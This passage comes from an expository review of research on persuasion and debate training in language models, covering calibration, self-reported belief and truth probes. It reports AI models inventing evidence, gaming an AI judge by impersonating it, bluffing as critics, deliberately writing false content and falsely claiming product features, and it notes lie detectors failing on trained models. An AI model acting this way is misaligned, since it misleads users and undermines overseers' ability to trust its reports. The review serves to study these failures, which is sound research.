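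These are correlations, and the listeners were very different. The juror was told to trust all evidence and could not check it, while people talking about British politics could doubt what they read. The juror's weights were also fixed, so it could not learn over many games that this prosecutor made things up. A shopping agent that accepts product descriptions as true is more like the juror, while a customer who reads reviews is more like the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

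### Do the models recognise their own inventions?

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the prosecutors knew they were making things up. They saved a version of each prosecutor before training, halfway through and at the end, and collected 100 invented claims from each version. Every version then judged each claim in all three sets as true or false.

When the model was questioned directly, the prompt contained a description of the case, the evidence and the claim. When it was questioned in role, the prompt contained the trial up to just before the model made the claim. The judge then interrupted with a question that the model had to answer truthfully for the court record.

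Claims the model invented later in training were easier to recognise as invented, whichever version of the model judged them. But when judging the same set of claims, later versions accepted more of them as true. If the researchers had asked each version only about its own inventions, these two trends would have partly cancelled out, because later versions were worse at judging claims but would have had easier ones to judge. All versions made more mistakes in role than when asked directly.

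Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to finding that persuasion training changes what a model reports believing. When asked directly, outside the argument and with no reward for convincing anyone, the trained models still accepted more falsehoods that helped their case. This fits the possibility that training on one task also affects the answers a model gives outside that task.

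There is a simpler explanation, though. All the claims in the test were false, so a model that had just become more likely to answer "true" to everything would show the same decline, even if it were no worse at telling real evidence from invented evidence. The test would also need to include real evidence to show whether the trained model had become worse at telling the two apart or just accepted more of both. Either change would make the model's private answers less reliable for a shop owner.

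The models also answered only "true" or "false". A model might change its answer whether its confidence in a claim rose from 45% to 55% or from 5% to 95%. The in-role answers are even harder to interpret as beliefs, because a model playing a prosecutor may stay in role even when told to be truthful. Wei and colleagues did not ask separately how likely a claim was to be true and how firmly the model could defend it.

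The researchers then tried to restore the models' ability to recognise invented claims by combining the persuasion reward with training in telling true claims from false ones. The training used invented claims, real evidence, real evidence with one detail changed, and paraphrases of real evidence, so that the models could not rely on length or style. Both models became nearly perfect at identifying invented claims, but they used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before.

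So the prosecutors didn't need to be mistaken about their claims to make them. This counts against the idea that a model has to believe its pitch to write it, at least when the listener is a juror who trusts all evidence. For the router shop, it means training the model to answer honestly in private would not by itself make its sales messages honest.

### Making misconduct costly

Instructions and good examples helped at first. Giving the prosecutors a list of 31 permitted strategies and 11 forbidden ones reduced forbidden strategies by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger one. Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 614 clean transcripts from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, which brought the reductions to 45.1% and 16.4%. Once reinforcement learning rewarded convictions, the models soon returned to the forbidden strategies, even though they acknowledged the rules in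 their written reasoning.

A penalty in the reward lasted better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden strategy that the auditor found:

$$r=\mu_3-\mu_0+0.1\,r_f-0.3\sum_k x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is 1 if strategy $k$ appears anywhere in the prosecutor's argument and 0 otherwise. The other terms, the rise in the juror's probability of conviction and a small reward for correct format, are the same as before. When the juror is stubborn, using a single forbidden strategy reduces the prosecutor's reward by a third of the most it can gain.

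After 200 training steps, the use of forbidden strategies had fallen by 56.7% in the smaller model and 55.3% in the larger one. In models first trained on the clean transcripts, it fell by 72.1% and 60.5%. The penalty also limited how convincing the prosecutors became. Their effect on the juror grew over training by 31.0% and 48.5% with the clean transcripts and by 27.3% and 26.0% without them, compared with about 75% and 130% in the original runs, which had no penalty.

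Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what probability to assign. Inventing and distorting evidence was harder to remove. This may be partly because $x_k$ doesn't count how often a strategy appears, so a prosecutor that has invented one witness gets no larger penalty for inventing five more. Penalizing each false claim would fix this, but it would depend even more on the auditor noticing every one.

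The penalty changed what the models did, but it did not significantly improve their ability to recognise inventions. The lessons in detection that Wei and colleagues gave the models improved recognition but had little effect on behaviour. A developer who has made a model's sales messages more honest therefore still has to check its private answers.

### Confidence before and after training

The courtroom experiment provides some evidence about expressed confidence. "Belief coercion", which was among the strategies that increased most during training, included stating a specific probability of guilt. For example, the trained model wrote that the evidence pushed the probability to over 90%. Misrepresentation also increased. It included presenting hedged evidence as a definite finding, which is very close to replacing "usually" with "will" in a router advertisement.

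Both measures count things other than confidence. Belief coercion includes telling the juror which verdict to reach, and misrepresentation includes misquoting a witness. The auditor was also told not to count general statements of certainty, such as calling guilt "beyond any doubt", as misrepresentation, so the trained prosecutors may have come to sound much more certain than these counts suggest.

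The table sets out what the main experiments measured. "Own success" means the model's forecast of whether it would persuade its listener.

| Experiment | Changes the weights? | Expressed confidence | Truth of the text | Reported belief | Own success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, courtroom | Yes | Partly, mixed with other strategies | Invented claims per game | True-or-false answers about invented claims | No |
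| Hackenburg and colleagues, best-of-n | No | No | Share of accurate claims | No | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, fine-tuning | Yes | No | Share of accurate claims | No | No |
| El and Zou, sales, votes and posts | Yes | No | Share of flagged messages | No | No |
| Dalmiere and colleagues, political texts | Yes | No | No | No | No |

No published study appears to have measured calibration before and after training a model to persuade. Wei and colleagues had saved versions of each prosecutor and lists of real and invented evidence, so they could have measured it by also asking for percentages and including the real evidence in the test.

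The experiments also don't measure the model's estimate of its own persuasiveness. El and Zou's text feedback trains the model to predict what the audience will think, which might teach it to forecast its own success quite accurately while its pitches become more misleading. El and Zou compared how often the trained models won, but did not ask the models to predict how often they would win.

Such a forecast would need careful interpretation, because persuasion training also makes the model better at persuading. The smaller prosecutor brought the stubborn juror to an average 59% probability of guilt before training and 96% after. If its forecast of the juror's final probability had risen from 59% to 90%, it would have become more confident but would still have been underconfident. A contest between equally trained models avoids this problem, because their average win rate stays at 50% however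 persuasive they become.

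## Debate training and models' estimates of winning

In debate training, two models argue for opposing answers, a judge chooses between them, and the winner is rewarded. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. They assumed that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. If so, a debater that inflates its claims will lose to an opponent that points out the exaggeration, and rewarding persuasion could make models state their confidence more honestly.

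### How an opponent can make boasting costly

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of claims that a router "will" fix a problem, and 60% of claims that it "usually" does. With no opponent, a model gets more reward for writing "will". Now suppose an opponent replies before the judge decides, and half the time it shows that "will" is an exaggeration, so the judge rejects the claim. The judge then accepts "will" only 45% of the time, but still accepts "usually" 60% of the time. With these numbers, honest wording gets more reward whenever the opponent exposes more than a third of the exaggerations. In the earlier example of a persuasion reward with a penalty, such an opponent would raise $d$, the chance that someone discovers a false claim, and the discovery would come before the sale.

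But the opponent also earns its reward by persuading. If it can persuade the judge to reject the honest claim 30% of the time, "usually" succeeds only 42% of the time, and boasting again earns more reward. The judge therefore has to tell sound objections from invented ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helps a weaker judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

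An opponent restrains only what a debater says in front of the judge. As in the courtroom game, the reward does not depend on the debater's private estimate of its chance of winning. The usual format also doesn't require debaters to state a probability. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, however, Lin and Hooi (2025) found that cooperating models mostly reached more accurate joint answers when they stated calibrated probabilities.

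### Training a solver and a critic

Early experiments tested whether debate helps the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models read a story, then argued for different answers to a question about it in front of a judge that had not read it. Making the debaters more persuasive through best-of-n selection made the judge more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters' weights on similar questions. Each debater had to defend the wrong answer about half the time. A judge can become more accurate from such debates even if both debaters overrate their chances of winning.

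In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a more capable model at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model's verdicts determine the reward. Reward hacking means exploiting mistakes in those verdicts instead of getting better at the task.

The task was competition-style mathematics. In the version without debate, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as the solver and wrote a solution, and a weaker model with fixed weights voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward, $r$, was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution, replied before the vote, and received a reward of $1-r$. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

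Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to use authoritative language and to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. After 30% of training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks, and its accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The peak was also slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more in practice than raising it, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

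The comparison supports the idea that an opponent can restrain exaggeration. Impersonating an approving judge is a way for a solver to make its answer look more certain than its mathematics justifies, and this stopped working once a critic could reply. But Kenton and colleagues did not collect the solver's own estimates of how likely its answers were to be correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether its self-assessment improved.

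The critic received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Its objections often correctly identified steps that the solver had skipped. But when a critic objects to nearly everything, its objections give the judge little information about which solutions are correct, even if its private judgment is good.

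The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. It invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the weak judge's verdicts more reliable, although the solver used its reply to make accusations in capital letters.

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using the correct answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict improved only slowly. The model could therefore learn to recognise correct solutions, but this doesn't show that the bluffing critic recognised them, because that critic never had this training.

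Debate also needed word limits to work. In early trials without them, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Mathematics also suits debate because a judge can check a step for itself, which it can't do in the same way with a claim about next year's sales.

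### Evolving prompts to win or to inform

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared rewards for persuasion and for truth in the same debate format. They evolved the prompts that told models how to argue, without training any model weights. Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters served as both debaters and judges.

The researchers started with 35 prompts in seven families, such as rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, the prompts competed in debates about short stories that the judge had not read. The researchers removed the weaker half of each family, and a model wrote new prompts based on the ones that remained. In the persuasion version, a prompt scored well if it won debates. In the truth version, the researchers scored pairs of opposing prompts by how often their debates led the judge to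 the correct answer.

After evolving the prompts for 20 generations, Reedi and colleagues compared the judge's accuracy on the questions used for evolution with its accuracy on new ones. A large drop on new questions would suggest that the prompts suited only the old ones. In ten of the twelve combinations of model size and number of questions, the drop was smaller, or the gain larger, for prompts evolved for persuasion than for prompts evolved for truth. The biggest difference, 13.9 percentage points, came from the smallest model with three questions in each set. With 100 questions, the results ranged from 3.2 points in favour of persuasion to 1.6 points in favour of truth, so the advantage of persuasion is much less certain than the 13.9-point difference suggests.

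Prompts that won more debates also tended to make the judge more accurate. In one run the correlation was 0.89, but that run included a family of deliberately bad prompts, which would strengthen the correlation.

The winning prompts are more revealing about confidence. In one run with the smallest model, rationality prompts led for most generations, but deception prompts overtook them in the last two. An early deception prompt told the model to overemphasise its qualifications. Later, longer ones told it to present itself as the leading authority, with "unparalleled expertise", and to claim that other experts agreed.

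Selection for persuasion thus favoured prompts that make a model overstate its own abilities. The researchers had included this tactic at the start and kept the families separate, so the tactic did not originate from selection. As with best-of-n selection, the model did not change.

### Arguing for what one already believes

Training would be more likely to change a model's beliefs if believing a claim helped it win. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for this advantage in o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model about 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, repeating and rewording the questions. They kept the 145 questions that all the models answered consistently and treated those answers as the models' prior beliefs.

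The models then debated every question in pairs, arguing both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when their side matched their prior belief, both in these debates and when they argued alone and answered the judge's questions.

If belief makes a model's arguments more convincing, a reward for winning would favour debaters that can convince themselves of any side they are assigned. This has a precedent in human debaters, who shift towards their assigned side after 15 minutes of preparation.

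The beliefs that debate training favours depend on how developers assign sides. If a model defends each answer equally often, a lasting belief in one of them helps in half its debates and hurts in the other half. Training would instead favour a belief that changes with the assigned side and might disappear after the debate. But if sounding sure of winning persuades judges, it helps on either side, so assigning sides at random doesn't remove the advantage. Debate training could therefore make a model overrate its debating skill without changing its opinions on the questions it debates.

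Carro and colleagues did not train any models, so their results can't show that either change happens. It isn't even clear that belief caused the advantage. The judge tended to favour the same answer to a question whoever defended it, choosing that answer in 84.5% of its verdicts on average when the debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously. Many of the dilemmas also have an answer that most people and models would prefer, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. Suppose a debater's prior belief matches the judge's favourite answer on 80% of questions. It would then win about 71% of the debates in which it argues for its belief, even if belief had no effect on how well it argues:

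$$0.8\times0.845+0.2\times0.155\approx0.71$$

Having each model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but the side that matches a model's belief may still be easier to defend.

A second test gave the opposite result. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments written by the same model on the same question, one for that model's prior belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat more often rated the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Models may therefore write good arguments for positions they don't hold.

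Models will also choose to argue against their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues let a model pick which side to argue. When they described a judge likely to disagree with the model's belief, it often switched to the judge's side, but it rarely switched without that description. A model that can work out what a listener wants to hear, and argue for it, has less to gain from changing its own belief.

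### How likely debaters think they are to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, directly measured debaters' confidence that they would win. They used ten models from five developers and six policy motions, such as whether professors should campaign on issues in their field. In each debate, both models wrote an opening speech without seeing their opponent's, then a rebuttal and a closing speech. After every speech, each model bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning and explained its reasoning. The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four conditions.

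| Opponent and information | Average bet after opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Both debaters above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, told the odds were exactly even | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| A copy, with bets visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

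Bets were private in the first three conditions and public in the fourth. Prasad and Nguyen say the fourth condition's prompt left out the statement that the odds were even, but the prompt in their appendix includes it, so the effect of making bets public is hard to interpret.

A researcher can tell whether these forecasts are overconfident without knowing who won, because exactly one debater wins each debate. Half of all bets therefore belong to winners. If the bets are probabilities, calibrated ones must average 50%, however good or bad the judge is. In debates between different models, the final bets averaged 83.3%, about 33 percentage points too high.

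This was useful because the verdicts were unreliable. Prasad and Nguyen asked a jury of six AI judges to decide the debates between different models. The jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of them, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7%. If that side had a 72% chance of winning, calibrated models would bet 72% when opposing the motion and 28% when supporting it, which still averages 50%. But without reliable verdicts, the bets can't show whether the more confident debaters won more often.

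Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both debaters to have more than a 75% chance of winning, which is true if both have the same information. But each debater placed its final bet after writing its own closing speech and before reading its opponent's, so two calibrated debaters could occasionally both be confident of winning because each had just written an unusually good speech.

In 37 of the 60 debates between different models, both debaters finished by putting their chance of winning above 75%, and in another 19 only one did. Only one debater can win each debate, so at most 56 of these 93 estimates can have been right, or about 60%. The estimates were therefore overconfident as a group, whatever the verdicts. In 32.5% of all 240 debates, both debaters finished above 75%.

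Winning a debate means doing better than an opponent, so the bets also measure how models rank themselves against others. In the first condition, a model may have expected to win because it thought it was the better debater. It can't have had that reason against an identical copy, but it may have thought it had the stronger side or had written the better speeches.

The average rise in confidence is also a mistake. A single debater may be right to become more confident when its opponent argues badly, but the average chance of winning across both sides can't rise. Whenever debaters estimated their chances, each had just seen its own latest speech but not the opponent's, and a careful forecaster would allow for that.

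Not every model behaved this way. Gemini 2.0 Flash's estimate of its chance of winning stayed at about 65% against other models and averaged below 50% against copies of itself. The estimate from Gemma 3, an open model from Google, rose from 67.5% to 88.3% against other models. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study by Meer and Van Wesep in which American college debaters put their chances at 65% on average. The students' estimates varied much more than the models'.

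### What the bets measure

The bets may not be pure probabilities. Prasad and Nguyen told the models to think of them as amounts of money. Their instructions for a later analysis describe the rules: a winner receives its own bet and its opponent's, and a loser forfeits its bet. Suppose a debater has a chance $p$ of winning and bets $b$, while its opponent bets $o$. If the winner gains both amounts, the debater's expected gain is

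$$p(b+o)-(1-p)b=(2p-1)b+po.$$

The best bet is then 100 when $p$ is even slightly above 50%, and 0 when it is below. Unlike the Brier score, this rule doesn't reward a debater for stating its true probability. One model reasoned that its copy would bet a lot, so it should bet the maximum. Another called its debate very close but decided to bet more than 50 to show confidence.

Deliberate overbetting probably explains only a small part of the result, however. Prasad and Nguyen had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each bet with the debater's written reasoning. It judged the bet too high for the reasoning in 3.1% of cases when different models debated, the condition with the most inflated bets, and in 10% to 12% of cases when a model debated a copy of itself. This check is limited because fewer than half of all the explanations stated a number, and a debater's reasoning may be as inflated as its bet.

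A bigger problem is that the models were still acting as debaters when they placed their bets. Each bet came straight after a speech the model had written to win, so it may reflect commitment to the case more than belief about the outcome. To help separate the two, researchers could show the finished debate to a fresh copy of the model, with no side to defend, and ask it who was likely to win. If the fresh copy's forecasts were calibrated, the inflated estimate would come from the role of debater rather than from a general fault in the model's judgment.

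Some of the inflation seems to come from considering only one side. When Prasad and Nguyen told models debating copies of themselves to think about why the opponent could win, the average bet rose 3 points during the debate, from 67.0% to 70.1%, instead of the 11 points it rose without that instruction. Similarly, the human debaters' confidence shifted partly because they had thought of more arguments for their own side. But the models still ended 20 points too high, so the instruction reduced the rise but did not correct the initial overconfidence.

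The initial overconfidence may also depend on the set-up. In an additional run with four speeches per debater, the average opening bet was 49.7%, very close to the correct 50%, and it rose to 58.6% by the end. Only five of the ten models could follow the format, and Prasad and Nguyen suggest that this selection explains the low starting point. But the same five models had opened at about 73% on average in the main debates between different models, and none had opened below 65%, so something else must have differed. The rise during the debate is the more reliable finding because it appeared in both runs.

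The results also do not show what made the models overconfident. All ten had already gone through training that could affect their confidence, and Prasad and Nguyen did not compare any of them with a version not trained to persuade. They tested the models between February and May 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced those ten.

Debate training allows that comparison. Kenton and colleagues saved versions of their model throughout training and had earlier and later ones compete. Researchers could ask each version what share of the judge's votes it expected to win as solver and as critic. The two actual shares always add up to 100%, so a version whose average forecasts added up to more would be overconfident about winning. If the excess grew during training, debate training would have made the model more overconfident.

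## Tests of whether models believe what they argue

A debater that puts its chance of winning at 83% mid-debate may believe that number or may just be staying in role. If it is only staying in role, asking it privately can still reveal its doubts, but if its own estimate has shifted, its private answer will contain the same error.

### Believing an answer and defending it

Asad and colleagues put their questions about belief and commitment to three open models from different families: Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. After each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be correct and how firmly it could defend that answer, choosing one of ten categories for each rating. The researchers converted the categories to scores from 0.05 to 0.95.

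The questions came from three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime consists of ethical dilemmas with two options. DeceptionBench puts the model in situations where a role or an incentive pushes it to mislead someone. The MASK questions concern known facts and disinformation. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, read each answer together with the reasoning behind it and flagged the deceptive ones. Human annotators mostly agreed with its labels, but labels from three other models matched only 70% to 82% of them.

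When the prompt told Qwen to answer the dilemmas incorrectly but appear honest, its commitment to the deceptive answers averaged 0.438 and its belief in them averaged 0.073. When the prompt also asked for maximum certainty, commitment rose to 0.850 and belief was 0.054. Qwen's honest answers to the same dilemmas scored 0.836 for commitment and 0.896 for belief. So when asked for maximum certainty, Qwen reported that it could defend false answers about as firmly as honest ones, even though it rated the false ones almost certainly wrong.

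Part of that jump is just the model following instructions. The added instruction was to report the highest confidence category it could justify, and the answer form labelled the commitment question "Confidence". But the instruction didn't inflate the answer to the belief question, although it could have, since the form labelled that question "Truth Confidence".

Qwen and GLM also gave deceptive answers when nobody had asked for a false one, in about half of the DeceptionBench scenarios and a quarter of the MASK items. In these answers, average commitment exceeded average belief by 0.03 to 0.31, depending on the model, benchmark and prompt. In the other answers, average belief exceeded average commitment. GPT-OSS gave too few deceptive answers for a reliable comparison.

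One DeceptionBench scenario casts the model as a salesperson who must make a counterfeit luxury product look authentic. Qwen recommended describing qualities that resemble those of luxury brands without naming any brand. It rated this answer 0.75 for commitment and 0.05 for belief. The belief score is hard to interpret because it isn't clear what it means for a sales tactic to be factually incorrect. Qwen may have been rating the impression the advertisement would create, or expressing disapproval. Belief scores are easier to interpret on MASK, whose questions have factual answers. Qwen's average belief there, under a neutral prompt, was 0.26 for deceptive answers and 0.71 for the others.

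The low scores might also have come from the prompt or the role. To check, Asad and colleagues showed each model its own question and answer in a new conversation, without the original instructions. Among answers given under the neutral prompt, Qwen and GLM now rated the deceptive ones between 0.16 and 0.56 on average and the others between 0.77 and 0.81. The router shop's private question would be a similar check. It would catch many misleading answers, though GLM's average of 0.56 on DeceptionBench would give the shop little warning.

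Customers see only the text, and commitment in it seems to influence them. In 37 of 47 comparisons (78.7%) between two deceptive answers to the same question, student annotators said the answer with higher reported commitment was more likely to influence them. One answer in each pair came from Qwen and the other from a version of Qwen with further training, so the answers may also have differed in other ways that readers liked.

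### Persuasive instructions and further training

One of the prompts came close to a persuasion task, telling the model to find the answer it believed was correct and deliver it "in the most confident and persuasive manner possible". Compared with the neutral prompt, Qwen's commitment rose by 0.12 on DeceptionBench and 0.13 on MASK, and its belief rose by 0.09 on both.

That resembles the human debaters, whose beliefs shifted before they spoke. But the persuasive prompt, unlike the neutral one, also asked for a correct answer. Qwen wrote new answers, which may have deserved more confidence. In the other two models, belief rose by less than 0.05 or not at all. The researchers did not have the models re-rate these answers in a new conversation, so Qwen's extra confidence might not have lasted without the persuasive instruction.

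Asad and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen on about 22,000 dilemmas, each paired with the unethical choice. None of the examples mentioned confidence or told the model to deceive. On DeceptionBench and MASK, which were not part of the training, average commitment rose by about 0.10 while average belief changed by 0.002 at most. The trained model also predicted much more often that, of two answers it had written, it would give the deceptive one. When asked, it still recognised at least 95% of its deceptive answers as deceptive, whereas the courtroom prosecutors became worse at recognising invented claims. But belief does not always stay low after training, since some models trained to give false answers reported high belief in them.

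A self-report also can't show what the model represented earlier. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a guessing game in which a user tells a model to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE". If the model later says its number was 7, it may have settled on 7 only when the user asked. Replaying the game with no randomness before that last question puts the model in exactly the same state each time, yet it can still give different numbers.

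Similarly, a model that rates its pitch as false afterwards may not have represented it as false while writing. Asad and colleagues looked for signs of this in the activations of Qwen and GPT-OSS. A simple classifier could tell deceptive answers from honest ones very well (AUROC of at least 0.92) using activations from when the models were judging finished answers. The same classifier did no better than randomly chosen directions on activations from when the models were writing the answers. The models could identify a misleading answer when asked, which is what the shop needs, but the study found no evidence that they tracked the deception as they wrote.

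### Reading beliefs from activations

Truth probes offer a check that doesn't depend on what the model reports. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used them to study models playing historical characters. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which is false. If a model playing Darwin asserts this, its activations might still represent the statement as false.

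The researchers fitted each probe to a model's activations for 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled its scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They then measured how far training moved the false claims that each of 15 characters would have believed on this scale. In other tests, the model's previous message already contained the false claim, and the user challenged it by replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Separate questions tested whether the model would reason from the claim.

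The researchers compared three kinds of training. The lightest was fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. The second, character training, taught the model to prefer in-character replies to its own ordinary ones, then trained it on descriptions of itself written as the character. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. For those models, they used false claims about topics such as crime, conspiracies and historical atrocities. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

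| Training | Probe shift towards "true" | Defended the false claim when challenged | Reasoned from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A shift of 0.05 means that the claims moved 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one, not that the model's confidence in them rose by five percentage points. The claims scored 0.43 after fine-tuning on in-character answers, so they must have started at about 0.38. They probably started that high because old scientific errors sound more plausible than most false statements. True statements that the characters would have accepted scored 0.86.

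This lightest training made the model speak convincingly as the character but not defend the character's errors when challenged. It defended true statements 65% of the time, so it wasn't giving in to every challenge. Character training made the model defend false claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but shifted the probe less than half as much. Like Qwen's answers, this shows that a model can become much more committed to a claim than its measured belief would suggest. Character training still changed more than the model's manner, as it also made the model 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern facts that its character would have rejected.

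The three shifts are not fully comparable. The 0.28 applies only to claims that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible, and claims on neutral topics hardly shifted. The 0.12 for character training is measured relative to similar false claims that the character would have rejected. It also comes from a middle layer, where a probe fitted to plain text failed to separate true statements from false ones in a chat. In a deeper layer, where the probe worked, the figure was 0.20. Character training may therefore have changed the model's representation of truth more than the table shows.

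### Can a prompt change more than speech?

Sturgeon and colleagues also instructed models to play the characters without changing their weights. The models adopted the identities perfectly, but the probes found little change in what they represented as true. Claims the character would have believed still scored higher than similar claims the character would have rejected, but their scores didn't reach the range of true statements.

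Longer conversations may have a stronger effect. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes feeding pre-written conversations to a model. In one, the model's side begins by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by claiming to be a god. For questions related to the conversation, the model's representation of factuality reversed, so the probe classified true answers as false and false answers as true. The representation stayed roughly the same for general questions.

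A long sales conversation could therefore distort what a model represents about the router while leaving its general knowledge intact. If so, it would be better to ask for an honest estimate in a new conversation than to interrupt the pitch. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses a design closer to persuasion, in which two models take sides on a topic and try to convince each other over several turns. This can show how far arguing shifts a model's position without any training.

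### How far to trust a probe

A truth probe may respond to something that often accompanies truth, such as how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text. This would be a particular problem with sales training, because a model that has written "this router will fix your calls" thousands of times would assign that sentence a high probability. A probe that partly measures likelihood could then indicate that the model believes the sentence even if it doesn't.

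There is some evidence that the probes measure more than this. Models fine-tuned on in-character answers defended about 7% of claims with low probe scores and 27% of those with high scores. The correlation was weak (0.21) but appeared for 14 of the 15 characters.

Training can also change how a model represents truth, so a probe fitted before training may no longer work. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore fitted new probes to each trained model. Related tools have failed on trained models. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models they had trained to keep a secret. One model wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, and it used feminine forms when translating the user's text into French, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

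Detectors that used activations or word probabilities had typically been right 81% to 85% of the time when a prompt told ordinary models to lie. On the models with secrets trained into them, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that read their written reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the secret. Persuasion training also changes a model's weights, so a detector that catches lies told because a prompt asked for them might miss lies from a model trained to sell.

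### Training a shop assistant to please

The fine-tuned models in the study of commitment and the study of characters learned from fixed examples of unethical choices, in-character answers or bad advice. Neither study rewarded a model for persuading anyone. The studies show that some training changes only speech and commitment while other training changes more, but they don't show which kind persuasion training would be.

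The amount of training doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained character models and misaligned models on the same number of examples, the misaligned ones still changed more. The researchers suggest that a model already contains Darwin as a role it can adopt, while harmful training changes broader associations. If so, a model might keep its estimates intact if it learns to play a salesperson, but might not if it learns a more general habit of treating convenient claims as true.

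*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to the router example. It tested a small Llama model as a shopping assistant, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. A customer wanted a particular feature, and the assistant's information confirmed that the cheapest product had it, ruled it out, or didn't settle the question.

| What the assistant's information indicated | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
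|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Because the three situations were equally common, about 73% of the assistant's positive claims were supported by the information it had before training, and 39% were afterwards. Liang and colleagues estimated what the model believed by asking it multiple-choice questions and using the probability it gave to each answer. They concluded that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

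One would expect this pattern if rewarding the assistant for pleasing customers changed only what it told them. But the assistant had a list of product features, so it had to do little more than read to know the truth. A model has no such list when it estimates its own chance of being right or of making a sale, so those estimates could be easier to distort.

The assistant's false claims also don't have to be lies in the human sense. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) contrasts deliberate deception with the behavior of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned that whining opens the door without having any idea what its owner believes. A sales model may likewise write "will" because the word has earned rewards. To test this, researchers could tell the model that the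 customer has already read the 60% figure. A model choosing its words for their effect on the customer would probably change its pitch, while one acting from habit would keep the same pitch.

### Does lying cost a model anything?

The theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others predicts a shift in belief only when $lL$, the chance of giving a lie away times the resulting loss, exceeds $D$, the loss from acting on a false belief. Keeping the truth and the lie apart is hard for a human liar, who has to remember the truth while speaking, but it may be easy for a model that can write the truth down where its readers won't see it. In one test by Asad and colleagues, a prompt told GPT-OSS to answer incorrectly, and the user asked for a blog post arguing that birds are government surveillance devices. The model noted in its reasoning that this was "obviously false", then wrote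 an enthusiastic article with invented statistics and rated it 0.65 for commitment and 0.05 for belief.

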